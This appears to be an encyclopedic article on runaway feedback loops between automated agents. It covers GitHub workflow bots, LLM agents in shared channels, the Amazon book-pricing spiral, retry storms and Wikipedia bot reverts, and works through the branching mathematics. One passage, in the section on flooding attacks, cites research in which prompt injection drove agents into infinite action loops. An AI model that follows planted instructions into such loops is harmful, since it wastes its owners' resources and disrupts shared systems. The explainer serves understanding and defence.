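# Runaway feedback loops between automated agents in a shared environment

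## What agents, triggers and shared environments are

A runaway feedback loop between automated agents occurs when programs in a shared environment keep triggering each other beyond any useful purpose, until something outside the loop stops them. Each program may do exactly what its owner built it to do. The harm comes from their interaction and ranges from a page history full of pointless edits to a large computing bill or a market price that collapses within minutes. Rule-following bots on Wikipedia and trading programs on stock exchanges formed such loops years before a language model could operate software.

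An agent is a program that acts without a person approving each step. Some agents follow fixed rules and are usually called bots, while others use a language model to choose their actions. A shared environment is a place whose state several agents read and change, such as a code repository, a wiki, a chat channel or a market. It can be as simple as a running count. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had large populations of language-model agents recommend unfamiliar songs, with or without a running count of earlier recommendations in view. When the agents could see the count, their recommendations snowballed into extreme results that had less and less to do with a song's own appeal, and they corrected these cascades less well than people do.

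An event is a recorded change in the environment, such as a new comment or a new version of a file. A trigger is the rule that starts an agent when an event occurs. On GitHub, a website where many software projects keep their code, a project's owners write triggers into a configuration file. The line `on: push` starts a program each time anyone uploads ("pushes") new code. One human action can start more than one run. GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* gives the example of a program that starts whenever someone opens or labels an issue (a ticket for a bug or a request). A person who opens an issue with two labels starts three runs.

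In a feedback loop, an agent's action leads, through other agents or the shared environment, to that same agent acting again.

### Two bots and one file

A hypothetical project has one configuration file and two bots, a formatter and a restorer. The formatter starts on every push and indents every file by two spaces. If this changes anything, it commits the result (saves a new version in the repository's history) and pushes it. A colleague set up the restorer a year earlier because an old script can only read the configuration file with four-space indentation. The restorer also starts on every push. If the file has any other indentation, it restores the four spaces, commits and pushes.

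1. At 9:00 a developer changes a timeout in the file from 30 seconds to 60 and pushes. The file has four-space indentation, so the restorer has nothing to do. The formatter rewrites the file with two spaces and pushes at 9:01.
2. That push starts both bots again. Now the formatter has nothing to do, and the restorer puts back the four spaces and pushes at 9:02.
3. The file is now, character for character, what the developer pushed at 9:00. The formatter rewrites it and pushes at 9:03.

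No one touches the repository again, but by 9:00 the next morning the bots have made 1,440 commits. If the project runs five minutes of tests on every push, the tests have used 120 hours of machine time. The developer's change from 30 to 60 is still in place.

Engineers would call this an oscillation, because the bots undo each other's changes and the file alternates between two states. The loop neither grows nor dies out, because each commit causes exactly one more (its reproduction number, the average number of further events that one event causes directly, is 1). No version of the file leaves both bots with nothing to do. Yet each bot works correctly on its own. After every run of the formatter, the file has two-space indentation, as the formatter's owner asked, and the formatter's log lists only successes. Switching off either bot ends the loop immediately.

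GitHub blocks the simplest form of this by default with a rule on the credentials that its workflows use, but owners can bypass the rule and sometimes need to. pantheon-org's *Workflow Cycle Prevention Fix* describes a similar loop that occurred in its own small software project. One program started on each push to the main branch, created a tag (a named marker on one version of the code) and pushed a commit. The new tag started a second program, which proposed a change and merged it back into the main branch, where it could start the first program again. The loop produced far more version releases than the project could use, rather than a state that alternated.

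### The machinery of a code repository

Many of the recorded cases come from code repositories. A pull request is a proposal to merge code changes from one branch, a separate line of work, into another. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes how people discuss the changes and the author updates them before they are merged. Continuous integration (CI) is the practice of committing code often to a shared repository and automatically building and testing it each time. According to GitHub's *Continuous integration*, the test results appear in the pull request, which helps identify the change that caused a failure. A dependency updater checks for newer versions of the outside packages a project uses and opens a pull request when it finds one. Dependabot, described in GitHub's *Dependabot version updates*, is a common example. A review bot reads a pull request and comments on it, often suggesting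 fixes.

An access token is a string of characters that a program uses instead of a password. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, a personal token has the same permissions as its owner, except any the owner has withheld. A bot with such a token acts on its owner's behalf, so a person's account name on an event is only weak evidence that the person performed the action.

Agents, triggers and shared environments are easy to combine. GitHub's review bot, Copilot code review, reviews a pull request once by default, but owners can set it to review every new push. It can also pass its suggestions to a coding agent, which opens another pull request with the fixes. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that the bot can also automatically review pull requests written by other bots, and that it now gives the same coding agent's work a full review. There is no loop as long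 as a person decides what happens next. A loop would form if a project let the coding agent respond to each review with a push and set the review bot to run on every push. At GitHub's default effort level, each cycle would cost an estimated $0.25 to $5 for the review alone.

Sometimes two tools avoid looping only because a person has to approve the changes. Dependabot opens pull requests to update version references in files that another GitHub tool generates and maintains, and GitHub tells users not to merge them. Because a person has to merge each one, the conflict produces only a few unwanted pull requests. If the project merged updates automatically and regenerated the files after every push, the two tools would keep overwriting each other's changes, as the formatter and the restorer do.

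People often take no visible part in reviewing code that agents write. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests that agents wrote in popular repositories. Of these, 20,621 had no recorded review. Among the 12,975 that did, other agents were the only reviewers of 7,625, or about 59%. People therefore visibly took part in reviewing roughly one in six of all the pull requests. These figures may overstate the absence of people, since someone may have read and merged the code without commenting. They also don't show how many of the exchanges between agents became loops. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) describes AI reviewers on AI-written pull requests as far less studied than the code agents write.

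### Agents that run on language models

Unlike the formatter, which can do only one thing, a language-model agent reads free text and chooses among many actions. In a small example from GitHub's *About Workflows*, a newly opened issue triggers the agent. A fixed-rule bot with that trigger might label every issue "triage", but the agent is instructed in plain English to analyse the issue and ask for additional details if it is unclear. The model therefore has to judge what counts as unclear and write the question.

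The trigger is still a rigid rule, a line in a configuration file that determines whether the agent starts. The model determines only what happens afterwards. A language model in the restorer's place might read the recent history, recognize the conflict and leave the file alone. It might instead open an issue to complain about the indentation, and that new event could trigger something else.

It would also rarely repeat itself word for word. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 tasks, such as finding an email or scheduling a meeting, with simulated tools that always gave the same output for the same input. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tools a model called and 0.69 for the details it passed to them. The final text was identical in under 5% of comparisons, even when the tools and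 their order matched. The models date from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 among them), and fresh runs of one task are not quite the same as successive turns in one conversation. Still, a filter for duplicate commits that would catch the formatter and the restorer within minutes could miss two language-model agents that repeat the same cycle in new words each time.

### What a runaway loop is easy to confuse with

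A single agent can get stuck in a loop without any other agents involved. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe an "infinite agentic loop" as a path inside an agent program that keeps calling a model, a tool or another step with no effective limit. They ran a source-code scanner over 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 such failures in 47 of them. In one, a planning program requests a plan from a model and tries to parse the answer. If parsing fails, the program discards the error and repeats the request, with no cap on attempts, time or cost. The affected projects are under 1% of the total, but the scanner covers only failures visible in the code, and the researchers found seven more failures that it had missed.

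The developer of that planning program can fix it by adding a cap on retries. A loop between agents usually passes through several people's programs, and no single file contains it. The distinction isn't sharp, though, because one agent can trigger itself through the environment. An agent that replies to every new comment in a thread will reply to its own comments unless someone has excluded them. Similarly, a program that starts on every push to a repository and then pushes code can trigger itself, which GitHub's rule on credentials exists to prevent. Each run exits cleanly, and the code may contain no loop, because it is the push to the repository that starts the next run. Stopping such an agent is therefore the same kind of problem as stopping the formatter and the restorer. Loops among several agents can also occur within one project. Of the 68 failures that Hou and colleagues confirmed,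 14 were conversations of this kind with no limit on the number of turns.

Colluding agents have a common aim, and the outcome serves it. Two pricing agents, for example, collude if they coordinate to keep prices high at the customers' expense. The formatter and the restorer are not colluding, because their aims are incompatible and their 1,440 commits benefit nobody. Neither contains any representation of the other, so there is no secret agreement between them to find.

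A flooding attack, also called a denial-of-service attack, can look identical to a runaway loop on a graph of server load. But an attacker has to keep sending requests to sustain a flood, while a runaway loop keeps itself going after a single trigger. Hou and colleagues therefore leave high-volume network attacks out of their study. They do count loops that a hostile user starts with a crafted input, since these continue even if the user is then blocked. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) cites earlier research in which prompt injection, meaning instructions planted in text that an agent reads, produced infinite action loops with over 80% success.

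### Useful work is a loop too

Forbidding all feedback loops would also prevent a great deal of good work. For example, a coding agent pushes a change, CI runs the tests, a test fails, the agent reads the failure and pushes a fix, and the tests run again. Programmers worked this way long before agents did. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) treats this kind of loop as the normal form of agent work, describing it as a bounded, goal-directed process in which actions, observations, feedback and the decision to stop stay connected over time.

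Unlike the formatter and the restorer, the test-and-fix loop has an end state, in which all tests pass, and each round gives the agent new information. It also has a bound if its owner set one. Hou and colleagues emphasize the bound and are strict about what counts as one. An exit that depends on the model's own output does not count, because the model may never produce that output. A limit on an inner step does not count either if the outer path can start that step afresh each time.

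We therefore can't distinguish a good loop from a bad one by its triggers alone. Suppose a test begins to fail at random, regardless of the code. The coding agent reads the failure, makes a harmless change and pushes it, and the test fails again. The triggers are the same as they were the day before, when the loop was fixing real bugs. To the agent, the tenth attempt looks much like the second, and its owner wanted it to be persistent.

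Better judgement in the agents may in some cases help stop a harmful loop that no participant recognises. But a formatter has no judgement to improve, and the developer who started the 1,440 commits had no reason to look at the repository again after 9:00.

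## When a loop grows, persists or dies out

The formatter and the restorer made one commit a minute all day because each commit caused exactly one more. If the restorer had ignored one push in ten at random, the exchange would have ended after about 19 commits on average. If each commit had caused two more, the number of commits would have doubled every minute. The outcome depends on the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of further commits that each commit causes.

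The expected number of events in a chain, T, includes the event that starts it. That event directly causes R others on average, and each of those starts a chain of its own with the same expected size, so T = 1 + R × T. For R below 1, this gives T = 1/(1 − R). The expected total is 2 events when R is 0.5, 5 when it is 0.8, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. A loop with R just below 1 ends, but it can do a lot of damage first, and a small rise in R makes it much longer.

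The formula holds only when R is below 1. Above 1, the expected number of events in the nth round of reactions is Rⁿ, and the total grows without limit. With an R of 1.2, that makes about 6 events in the tenth round, 38 in the twentieth and 9,100 in the fiftieth.

When each event causes an average of exactly one more, the outcome depends on whether that number varies. If every event causes exactly one more, the loop persists at the same level for ever. If the number varies by chance (sometimes none, sometimes two), every chain eventually dies out, because at some point nothing reacts. Some chains last so long, though, that the average length is infinite.

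An exchange between two parties who send at most one reply to each message can't grow, since R can't exceed 1. Two mail programs that acknowledge every message, including each other's acknowledgements, can fill a mailbox, but only at a steady pace. A loop can grow only if some events cause two or more others.

R also doesn't measure how fast a loop runs. Fifty rounds take about four minutes if each reaction takes five seconds, and about seven weeks if the agents act once a day.

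### Five agents in one channel

Suppose five agents share a chat channel, and each independently answers any other agent's message with probability p. Every message has four potential repliers, so it draws R = 4p replies on average. At p = 0.2, R is 0.8, and a thread started by one of the agents averages 5 messages, including the first. Nobody answers the opening message in 41% of cases (0.8⁴), but the standard deviation is about 9 messages, and a thread occasionally runs to 30 or more.

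At p = 0.3, R is 1.2 and the expected number of messages grows without limit, but most threads still end quickly. Let q be the probability that a thread dies out. A thread dies out only if each of the four other agents either stays silent (probability 0.7) or sends an answer whose own thread dies out (probability 0.3 × q). So q = (0.7 + 0.3q)⁴. Although 1 also satisfies this equation, the correct value is the smaller solution, about 0.60.

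A dangerous configuration can therefore pass its tests. A developer who posts one test message has a 60% chance of seeing the conversation end by itself. Three trials in a row all end harmlessly 21% of the time, and five in a row 8%. The developer would also find little warning in the logs of the harmless trials, because threads that die out at p = 0.3 average 5.4 messages, compared with 5 in the safe channel.

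Tests are even less informative when agents react alike. Suppose the four other agents run on the same model and either all answer a message (30% of the time) or all ignore it. R is still 1.2, but now 88% of threads die out, and a set of five trials has about a 50% chance of ending with no runaway loop.

Now someone adds a sixth agent that behaves just like the others. Every message has five potential repliers, so R = 5p.

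| Agents | p | R | Expected messages per thread | Threads that die out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 5 | all |
| 6 | 0.2 | 1.0 | no finite average | all, eventually |
| 5 | 0.3 | 1.2 | no finite average | about 60% |
| 6 | 0.3 | 1.5 | no finite average | about 32% |

None of the original five agents has changed, and testing the new agent alone would reveal nothing wrong with it. A channel of n such agents reaches an R of 1 when p is 1/(n − 1), which is 25% for five agents, 20% for six and 5% for twenty-one.

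Wang (2026), in *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, applies the same mathematics to agents that create further agents. Here R is the average number of helpers an agent creates multiplied by the probability that a helper receives permission to take irreversible actions, such as deploying code. An agent can create ten helpers and still have an R of 0.5 if only one in twenty gets that permission. If R is 0.8 and each agent with permission has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the tree of agents is about 1 in 2,000. If R is above 1 and the tree has no size limit, making each agent more careful can't reduce the chance of a catastrophe below the chance that the tree never dies out, which would be 40% with the reply pattern of the five-agent channel at p = 0.3.

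A limit on depth removes that floor. But Wang warns that a real tree may be much larger than its expected size, and that the calculation assumes agents fail independently. A defect they all share keeps the risk up no matter how reliable each agent otherwise is.

### Loops that multiply a quantity

A loop can also run away without producing more events per day. In April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon offered new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print developmental biology book, for millions of dollars. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen (2011) worked out why by reloading the page over several days. Once a day, one seller, profnath, set its price to 0.9983 times that of the other, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

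Each full round therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. They rose by 27% a day and doubled roughly every three days. At the end of Eisen's second day of watching, the higher price was $3,536,675.57. Multiplying it by the same factor eight more times gives, to within a hundred dollars, the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. From there, it would take about 51 rounds, or seven weeks, for the same two rules to bring the price back to its peak.

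Each rule was reasonable on its own, but neither had an upper limit. Profnath wanted to be the cheapest seller by a tiny margin. Eisen's preferred guess is that bordeebook didn't own the book. It would then have had to buy a copy elsewhere to fill an order, so it needed a price well above its rival's.

Whether a quantity grows or shrinks in a loop depends on the factor by which one full round multiplies it. If two sellers each undercut the other by 1%, the factor is about 0.98 and prices fall towards zero. If the factor is above 1, prices rise. The Amazon loop had a steady two price changes a day, so its R, counted in events, was exactly 1 even as prices rose, and an alarm on the number of price changes would never have gone off.

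### Delay and overshoot

The sellers could at least see each other's current price. Agents that act on outdated information can destabilise a quantity they are all trying to hold steady.

Suppose three agents share the job of keeping ten servers running. Each checks the count every three minutes, and their checks are staggered so that one happens every minute. An agent that finds too few servers orders the missing number to start, and an agent that finds too many orders the surplus to stop. Either order takes three minutes to show up in the count. Now suppose that four of the ten servers crash.

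| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers running | 6 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 18 | 14 | 6 | 0 |
| Order placed | +4 | +4 | +4 | 0 | −4 | −8 | −8 | −4 | +4 | +10 |

The first agent correctly ordered four servers to bring the count from six to ten. A minute or two later, the other two agents still saw six servers, so each ordered four more. The count rose to 18, and the agents then corrected the surplus several times over as well, until no servers were left. Each order was right for the count the agent saw, but that count left out orders already on their way. If the agents could see those orders, the first would order four servers and the others none. Alternatively, if each agent corrected only a quarter of the gap it saw, the count would settle close to ten, with an overshoot of less than one server.

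Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, report a real incident that looked outwardly similar. It involved the program that managed a cluster of servers for a commercial gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users, and the number of active servers oscillated.

### Loops that outlast their cause

Some loops start only when a temporary problem pushes a system into a bad state, and then keep it there after the problem has gone. Bronson and colleagues set out a general framework for these "metastable failures" in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), drawing on failures at Facebook. Part of the Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025 followed this pattern.

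The most common version is the retry storm, which Farahbakhsh and colleagues simulated with two programs, a server and a retrier. The server can handle 35 requests per time step, and clients send 30. The retrier passes these requests to the server and resends any that aren't acknowledged within four steps. This works well in normal conditions. A small surge in demand creates a queue that then clears, but after a larger surge the queue keeps growing even though demand has returned to 30.

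The difference is due to the waiting time. Once requests wait longer than four steps, the retrier sends each of them at least twice, so the server receives 60 or more per step but can handle only 35. The queue and the wait grow, and the retrier sends each request a third and a fourth time. The server then uses much of its capacity to acknowledge copies of requests it has already served. In terms of R, a request causes no retries while the queue is short and one or more when it is long. The same two programs with the same settings can therefore be in either of two states, depending on what happened earlier. A coding agent that restarts its tests whenever the results are slow to arrive could act like the retrier in a busy repository.

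In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) reviewed hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures, then added one from inside Twitter. Retries sustained more than half of the public cases. The outages typically lasted 4 to 10 hours, though one at IBM lasted more than three days. At least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in a decade were metastable failures. Because companies publish reports mainly on their worst incidents, and the researchers sometimes had only thin descriptions to judge from, these numbers are better evidence that metastable failures recur in serious outages than of how common they are overall.

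Engineers usually begin by fixing the first cause, for example by undoing a faulty configuration change, but this is not enough to end a metastable failure. In over half of the incidents they also had to shed load, refusing or slowing part of the incoming work until the system could catch up. Huang and colleagues derive the load below which recovery is certain. It is the system's normal capacity divided by the largest factor by which the loop can multiply the work. If overload also reduces capacity, the threshold is further divided by the factor of that reduction. With a cap of two retries per request, the loop can at most triple the work, so a server with a capacity of 35 per step is sure to recover by itself only if normal demand is below about 12. At a demand of 30, it remains vulnerable even with the cap. With unlimited retries, no level of demand is safe.

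Most operators accept that vulnerability because avoiding it is expensive. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. A cache, which keeps copies of recent answers, handles 90% of requests, so the operator can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails, the database faces ten times the load it can handle. Requests time out before the database can answer them, so the cache never refills. By contrast, a database cluster that normally ran at 10% to 30% of its capacity recovered on its own after a severe load spike ended.

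Brooker (2021) welcomed the work of Bronson and colleagues but thought it overstated its novelty, since such problems were already familiar in control engineering, health care and operations research. Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that earlier work describes the symptom, overload, and misses cases without overload, such as the oscillating servers. They attribute the failures to a cycle of parts that destabilise one another by stabilising themselves after a shock. That description also fits the formatter and the restorer, each of which corrects the file by its own standard. It also suggests different remedies. In their retry example, a server can escape the retry storm without turning any clients away if it handles original requests before retries.

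Engineers can predict this danger to some extent. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory with simulators and emulators to predict the conditions under which a service becomes vulnerable. But each service needs its own model, and when agents with different owners share an environment, there may be nobody who has all the details needed to build one.

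### Five kinds of instability

Runaway growth is one of several ways in which a group of interacting agents can become unstable. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways for groups of agents to fail: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. It also lists seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. One of them, destabilising dynamics, covers systems whose members adapt to one another and so become hard to predict or control. It takes five forms.

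- **Feedback loops** can amplify or dampen a system's behaviour. The best-known example is the 2010 flash crash.
- **Cyclic behaviour** occurs when agents keep adjusting to each other and never settle. A simple learning method that reliably finds the best strategy for one agent can go round in circles when several agents use it.
- **Chaos** means that tiny differences at the start lead to entirely different outcomes. In mathematical models of learning agents it can become the norm as their number grows, but the researchers knew of no case among the most advanced AI systems of early 2025.
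- **Phase transitions** are abrupt changes in the behaviour of the whole system after a small external change, such as the arrival of new agents.
- **Distributional shift** occurs when an agent meets conditions unlike those of its training, in this case because other agents have changed what they do.

The categories overlap, and this section's examples fall under several of them. The Amazon prices are a feedback loop. The formatter and the restorer repeat a cycle, although neither learns anything. The sixth agent in the chat channel resembles a phase transition, since adding one more participant of the same kind raises the group's R from below 1 to above 1.

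Hammond and colleagues particularly emphasise speed. Competition favours agents that act much faster than the people who oversee them, which leaves those people less time to step in. They also worry about agents that seem diverse but run on the same few models, and so may all react at once. In the channel example, that kind of correlation made failures rarer in testing without making the configuration any safer. Most of their evidence on such dynamics came from small, abstract games with simple learning programs.

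### Why R does not stay constant

The calculations for the chat channel assume that every message is equally likely to get an answer, however long the thread has run. With real agents, that likelihood can rise or fall as the thread gets longer.

No loop grows forever, because agents eventually reach a limit on how many messages they can send. Suppose each of the five agents can write at most ten messages a minute. At an R of 1.2, a thread that survives its first rounds grows until the channel carries 50 messages a minute, then stays at that rate. The agents leave the surplus messages unanswered, so each message now causes one more on average, which means R has fallen to 1. Traffic is then flat, so looking for growth won't reveal the loop. A daily budget stops the loop, but only temporarily. If each agent may send 1,000 messages a day, the loop ends after at most 5,000, but the configuration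 is as dangerous as before, and the first message after midnight can restart it.

Agents may also change their behaviour in response to what they see. R falls if a language-model agent recognises the repetition and stops answering. It rises if activity attracts more activity, as in the study by Hashemi and colleagues, where agents' song recommendations snowballed when they could see a running count. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) measured such a response. Each agent in a simulated social network saw how many of the accounts it followed had shared a post, then decided whether to share it. The decision depended on that number and on the post's content. By measuring how a single agent responded to both, the researchers could predict whether a post would spread through the whole network, but predictions that ignored the number of accounts that had shared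 it failed.

Those simulations also had tipping points. A post could stall when few agents shared it at the start and take off when more did. The chat-channel model has no tipping point, because each message sets off its own chain regardless of the others. When agents respond to how many others have acted, a test with one opening message may give an R well below 1 without predicting what happens when twenty arrive together.

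The best field measurements so far come from Moltbook, a social network launched in January 2026 on which only AI agents may post. Its conversations mostly end immediately. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) reports 0.07 replies per comment in the first three and a half days, with 93.5% of comments getting none. *Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) covers the first week and breaks the figures down by depth. In threads with at least one comment, the opening post received 5.57 direct replies on average, each comment on the post received 0.153, and each reply to such a comment received 0.008. R was therefore far below 1 after the first step and kept falling.

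Even so, the simple formula predicts the average thread length well here. Eziz estimated a single R of about 0.154 for all comments, which gives 5.57/(1 − 0.154), or about 6.6 comments per thread, close to the observed average of 6.43. The loop died out even though the agents were very fast, with half of the replies coming within five seconds. Eziz attributes this to agents rarely returning to a thread, but notes that the platform's ranking of posts, its moderation or the agents' schedules could produce the same numbers. If so, a redesign that notified every agent of every reply might raise R without any change to the agents.

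However, an average can hide the threads that matter most. In a larger sample of 519,297 Moltbook threads, *Form Without Function* (2026) found that 85.6% contained no reply to any comment and only 0.5% went three or more levels deep, but the deepest reached 47 levels. If R had been 0.154 throughout, a thread that deep would have been almost impossible, even among half a million. Something must have kept R close to 1 in that thread for dozens of rounds, perhaps two agents that always answered each other.

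Designers can also lower R deliberately. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) describes a multiplayer game whose characters run on a language model. The game makes a reply less likely as a chain of replies gets longer. In a comparison with and without this rule, the rule shortened the chains and raised the share of events that characters started themselves from 61.5% to 77.3%, because chains of replies no longer crowded those events out. In the five-agent channel, if R begins at 1.2 but shrinks by a fifth with every step, no thread can grow for long, and the expected total is about 5.2 messages.

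## Wikipedia bots that undo each other's edits

An oscillation like the one between the formatter and the restorer requires two agents that repeatedly set the same thing to incompatible states. They don't have to react to each other directly. The formatter and the restorer run on every push, but two bots that each checked the same file once a month would undo each other's changes just as reliably, only more slowly. The thing they change can be as small as one label on an issue, as in a loop in the code repository of Gemini CLI, a Google programming tool.

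Wikipedia is a good place to look for oscillations because it keeps nearly every version of every page, along with the account that saved it. Bots have worked there since 2002, and in 2014 they made about 15% of all edits across the language editions. In 2017, two research teams published studies of how often these bots undo each other's work. One found conflicts that could last for years, while the other found that most of the reverts were routine maintenance.

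### A decade of reverts

Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017), in *Even good bots fight*, analysed the edits to 13 language editions of Wikipedia over roughly its first ten years. They identified 1,549 bots and counted how often one reverted another, or undid its edit by restoring an earlier version of the article. They found reverts by computing a hash (a short fingerprint of the whole text) for every version. When a hash reappeared, someone had restored an old version, and the researchers counted this as a revert of whoever had made the first change after that version. By this definition, the restorer's push at 9:02 and the formatter's push at 9:03 each count as a revert of the other agent.

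Over the decade, each bot on the English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times on average, compared with 24 times in the German edition and 185 in the Portuguese. Human editors on the English Wikipedia reverted each other about 3 times on average. These averages mostly reflect how much bots edit. The gap between the German and Portuguese bots disappeared once the researchers accounted for the number of edits, and reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of people's.

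Successive reverts between two bots were typically a month apart, whereas those between two people were typically two minutes, a day or a year apart. People can follow a few articles with tools that report changes immediately. Bots work through large numbers of articles, and Wikipedia's rules usually require them to wait ten seconds between edits, or five if they fight vandalism. With a ten-second wait, a bot would need almost four months to edit a million pages.

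Bots also reverted each other back more often than people did, whose reverts were mostly one-sided. The number of reverts between bots kept rising even as growth in the number of bots slowed, and the share of bot pairs that had reverted each other did not fall. Tsvetkova and colleagues inferred that bot owners had not become quicker at spotting conflicts, and that these "sterile 'fights' may sometimes continue for years". They suggested that the cause was Wikipedia's bottom-up organisation, in which individual editors create and run bots without a formal way to coordinate with other owners.

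Most of these reverts involved bots that maintained links between language editions, such as the link from the English article on Japan to the French one. In 2013 many editions began to get these links from Wikidata, a central database. The researchers therefore believed that the conflict they described had ended before they published.

### What the bots were doing

The study received wide press coverage, which surprised Geiger and Halfaker, who had each spent more than ten years in the Wikipedia community. In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2017), they repeated the analysis with new data. They covered only seven language editions but extended the period to the end of 2016, and found 561,936 reverts of one bot by another in articles. These made up between 0.5% and 1% of bots' edits to articles in each language. They then examined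 individual cases by reading the edits, the bots' applications for approval and the discussions on their owners' pages.

One of the supposed fights took place on a page that redirected readers from an alternative title to the article on relations between Japan and the United States. In February 2009 an editor renamed the article, adding spaces around the dash in its title, and a bot named Xqbot updated the redirect to point to the new title. Later that year another editor removed the spaces, and a second bot, DarknessBot, updated the redirect to match. This restored the redirect's earlier text exactly, so DarknessBot had reverted Xqbot. But both bots ran the same code for this task, and either would have made the other's edit if it had got there first.

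Interlanguage links produced the same pattern on a larger scale. When someone renamed an article, bots had to update the links to it in every other language edition. If someone else later restored the old name, bots had to change the links back, and each of those changes counted as a revert. This may be why Tsvetkova and colleagues found many of the same articles, such as those on Uzbekistan and Niels Bohr, among the most contested in several languages.

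In March 2013, a bot called Addbot undid 146,614 contributions by other bots to the English Wikipedia in 20 days. It was removing interlanguage links that Wikidata had made redundant. Its operator, Adam Shoreland, had applied for permission in February, and the group that approves bots discussed and approved the plan within two days. He also obtained approval from other language editions and published a page showing where the bot would run. This would be the worst bot conflict on record if measured by the number of reverts, but the community had agreed to it in advance.

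Geiger and Halfaker found 54,946 reverts between bots on a single non-article page, where editors report vandals. Some bots add reports to the page, and others remove them once an administrator has decided what to do. Because the page is a queue, it returns to an earlier state whenever the bots clear it.

The researchers found no general way to separate conflict from maintenance using only data such as account names and times, so they used edit summaries, the short notes that describe each edit. They wrote more than 60 text patterns to sort the reverts by task, checked random samples by hand and refined the patterns until few cases remained unclassified. Redirect repair and interlanguage links accounted for 95.8% of the reverts in articles.

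Their cautious estimate is that at most 4% of the reverts were conflicts. This counts every revert that they identified as a bot fight, that they could not classify, or that had the word "revert" in its summary. They then kept only reverts of edits less than 180 days old where the same two bots had clashed more than once on the same page. This left 3,007 reverts, or about 0.5% of the total.

### Real oscillations

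One way to tell a conflict between bots from maintenance is to ask whether they would keep undoing each other's edits if everyone else on Wikipedia stopped editing. Xqbot and DarknessBot would have had nothing to do, because each of their edits followed a person's decision to rename an article. Neither bot's edits caused the other's, so the reproduction number (R) was 0. In a real oscillation, each edit would trigger the next without any outside cause, and R would be 1.

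Geiger and Halfaker found several cases of Wikipedia bots undoing each other's edits. Mathbot maintained alphabetical lists of mathematicians and mathematical topics, and wrote its links in a long form that gave each page's name twice. Every month or two, FrescoBot shortened these links, and Mathbot's next daily update restored the long form. This continued from April 2010 to October 2012 and produced 41 reverts. The two forms look identical to readers, which may help explain why nobody noticed for more than two years. The bots' developers did not disagree about the links, and one of them fixed the problem after someone pointed it out.

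In July 2016 two other bots, CyberBot II and AnomieBOT, made 41 reverts on one page in four days. CyberBot II was supposed to repair references with dead links by adding an archived copy, but a bug made it delete part of the reference instead. AnomieBOT, which fixes broken references, put the missing part back. The two reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages before CyberBot II's developer disabled the bot and corrected the bug.

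A third pair, in August 2009, had contradictory instructions. Editors had decided to rename a category of Super Nintendo games, and an administrator told Cydebot to move the articles to the new name. But the administrator forgot to remove an old redirect with an instruction for RussBot to move them back. RussBot's developer was watching the bot closely, noticed the problem and deleted the redirect.

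### Where the two studies disagree

The studies differ first on whether a revert shows disagreement. Between people, it is a reasonable sign, since earlier research had found that the more reverts a page had, the more likely Wikipedians were to label it a conflict. The redirect bots show that a revert between bots is not a reasonable sign of disagreement.

Tsvetkova and colleagues found that bots reverted each other back and forth, but they followed each pair of bots across all articles together. If Xqbot updates a redirect after DarknessBot on one page, and DarknessBot updates one after Xqbot on another, the pair appears to have exchanged reverts. Geiger and Halfaker counted each page separately and found that 93.9% of reverts were not reverted in return on the same article, and that only about 1.5% belonged to exchanges of more than two reverts. This is the best evidence in the dispute,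 because a real oscillation has to return to the same page.

The two teams also disagree about what long delays mean. Tsvetkova and colleagues thought reverts spread over years suggested fights that nobody had stopped. Geiger and Halfaker found a median of 62 days between an edit and its revert, and took long delays as a sign of maintenance, since editors may have changed their minds about a title or a policy in the meantime. A long delay is not reliable evidence of either. People are least likely to notice a slow conflict between bots that rarely visit a page, as with Mathbot and FrescoBot. If one of the bots in a conflict ran only once a year, the 180-day limit in the lower estimate would remove many of the reverts in that conflict.

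Geiger and Halfaker have the stronger case in arguing that Wikipedia had not lost control of its bots. The English edition has had a bot approval group since 2004, and Wikipedians had already identified and resolved every real conflict the two researchers found. Still, approval did not prevent the conflicts, and one lasted two and a half years.

Both methods detect only exact restorations of an earlier text, so they can miss a revert if someone corrects a typo elsewhere on the page between two bots' edits. Tsvetkova and colleagues had no information about why a bot made an edit. Geiger and Halfaker had the edit summaries, but these contain only what a developer programmed the bot to report. For example, CyberBot II's summaries still read "Rescuing 1 sources" while it was deleting references.

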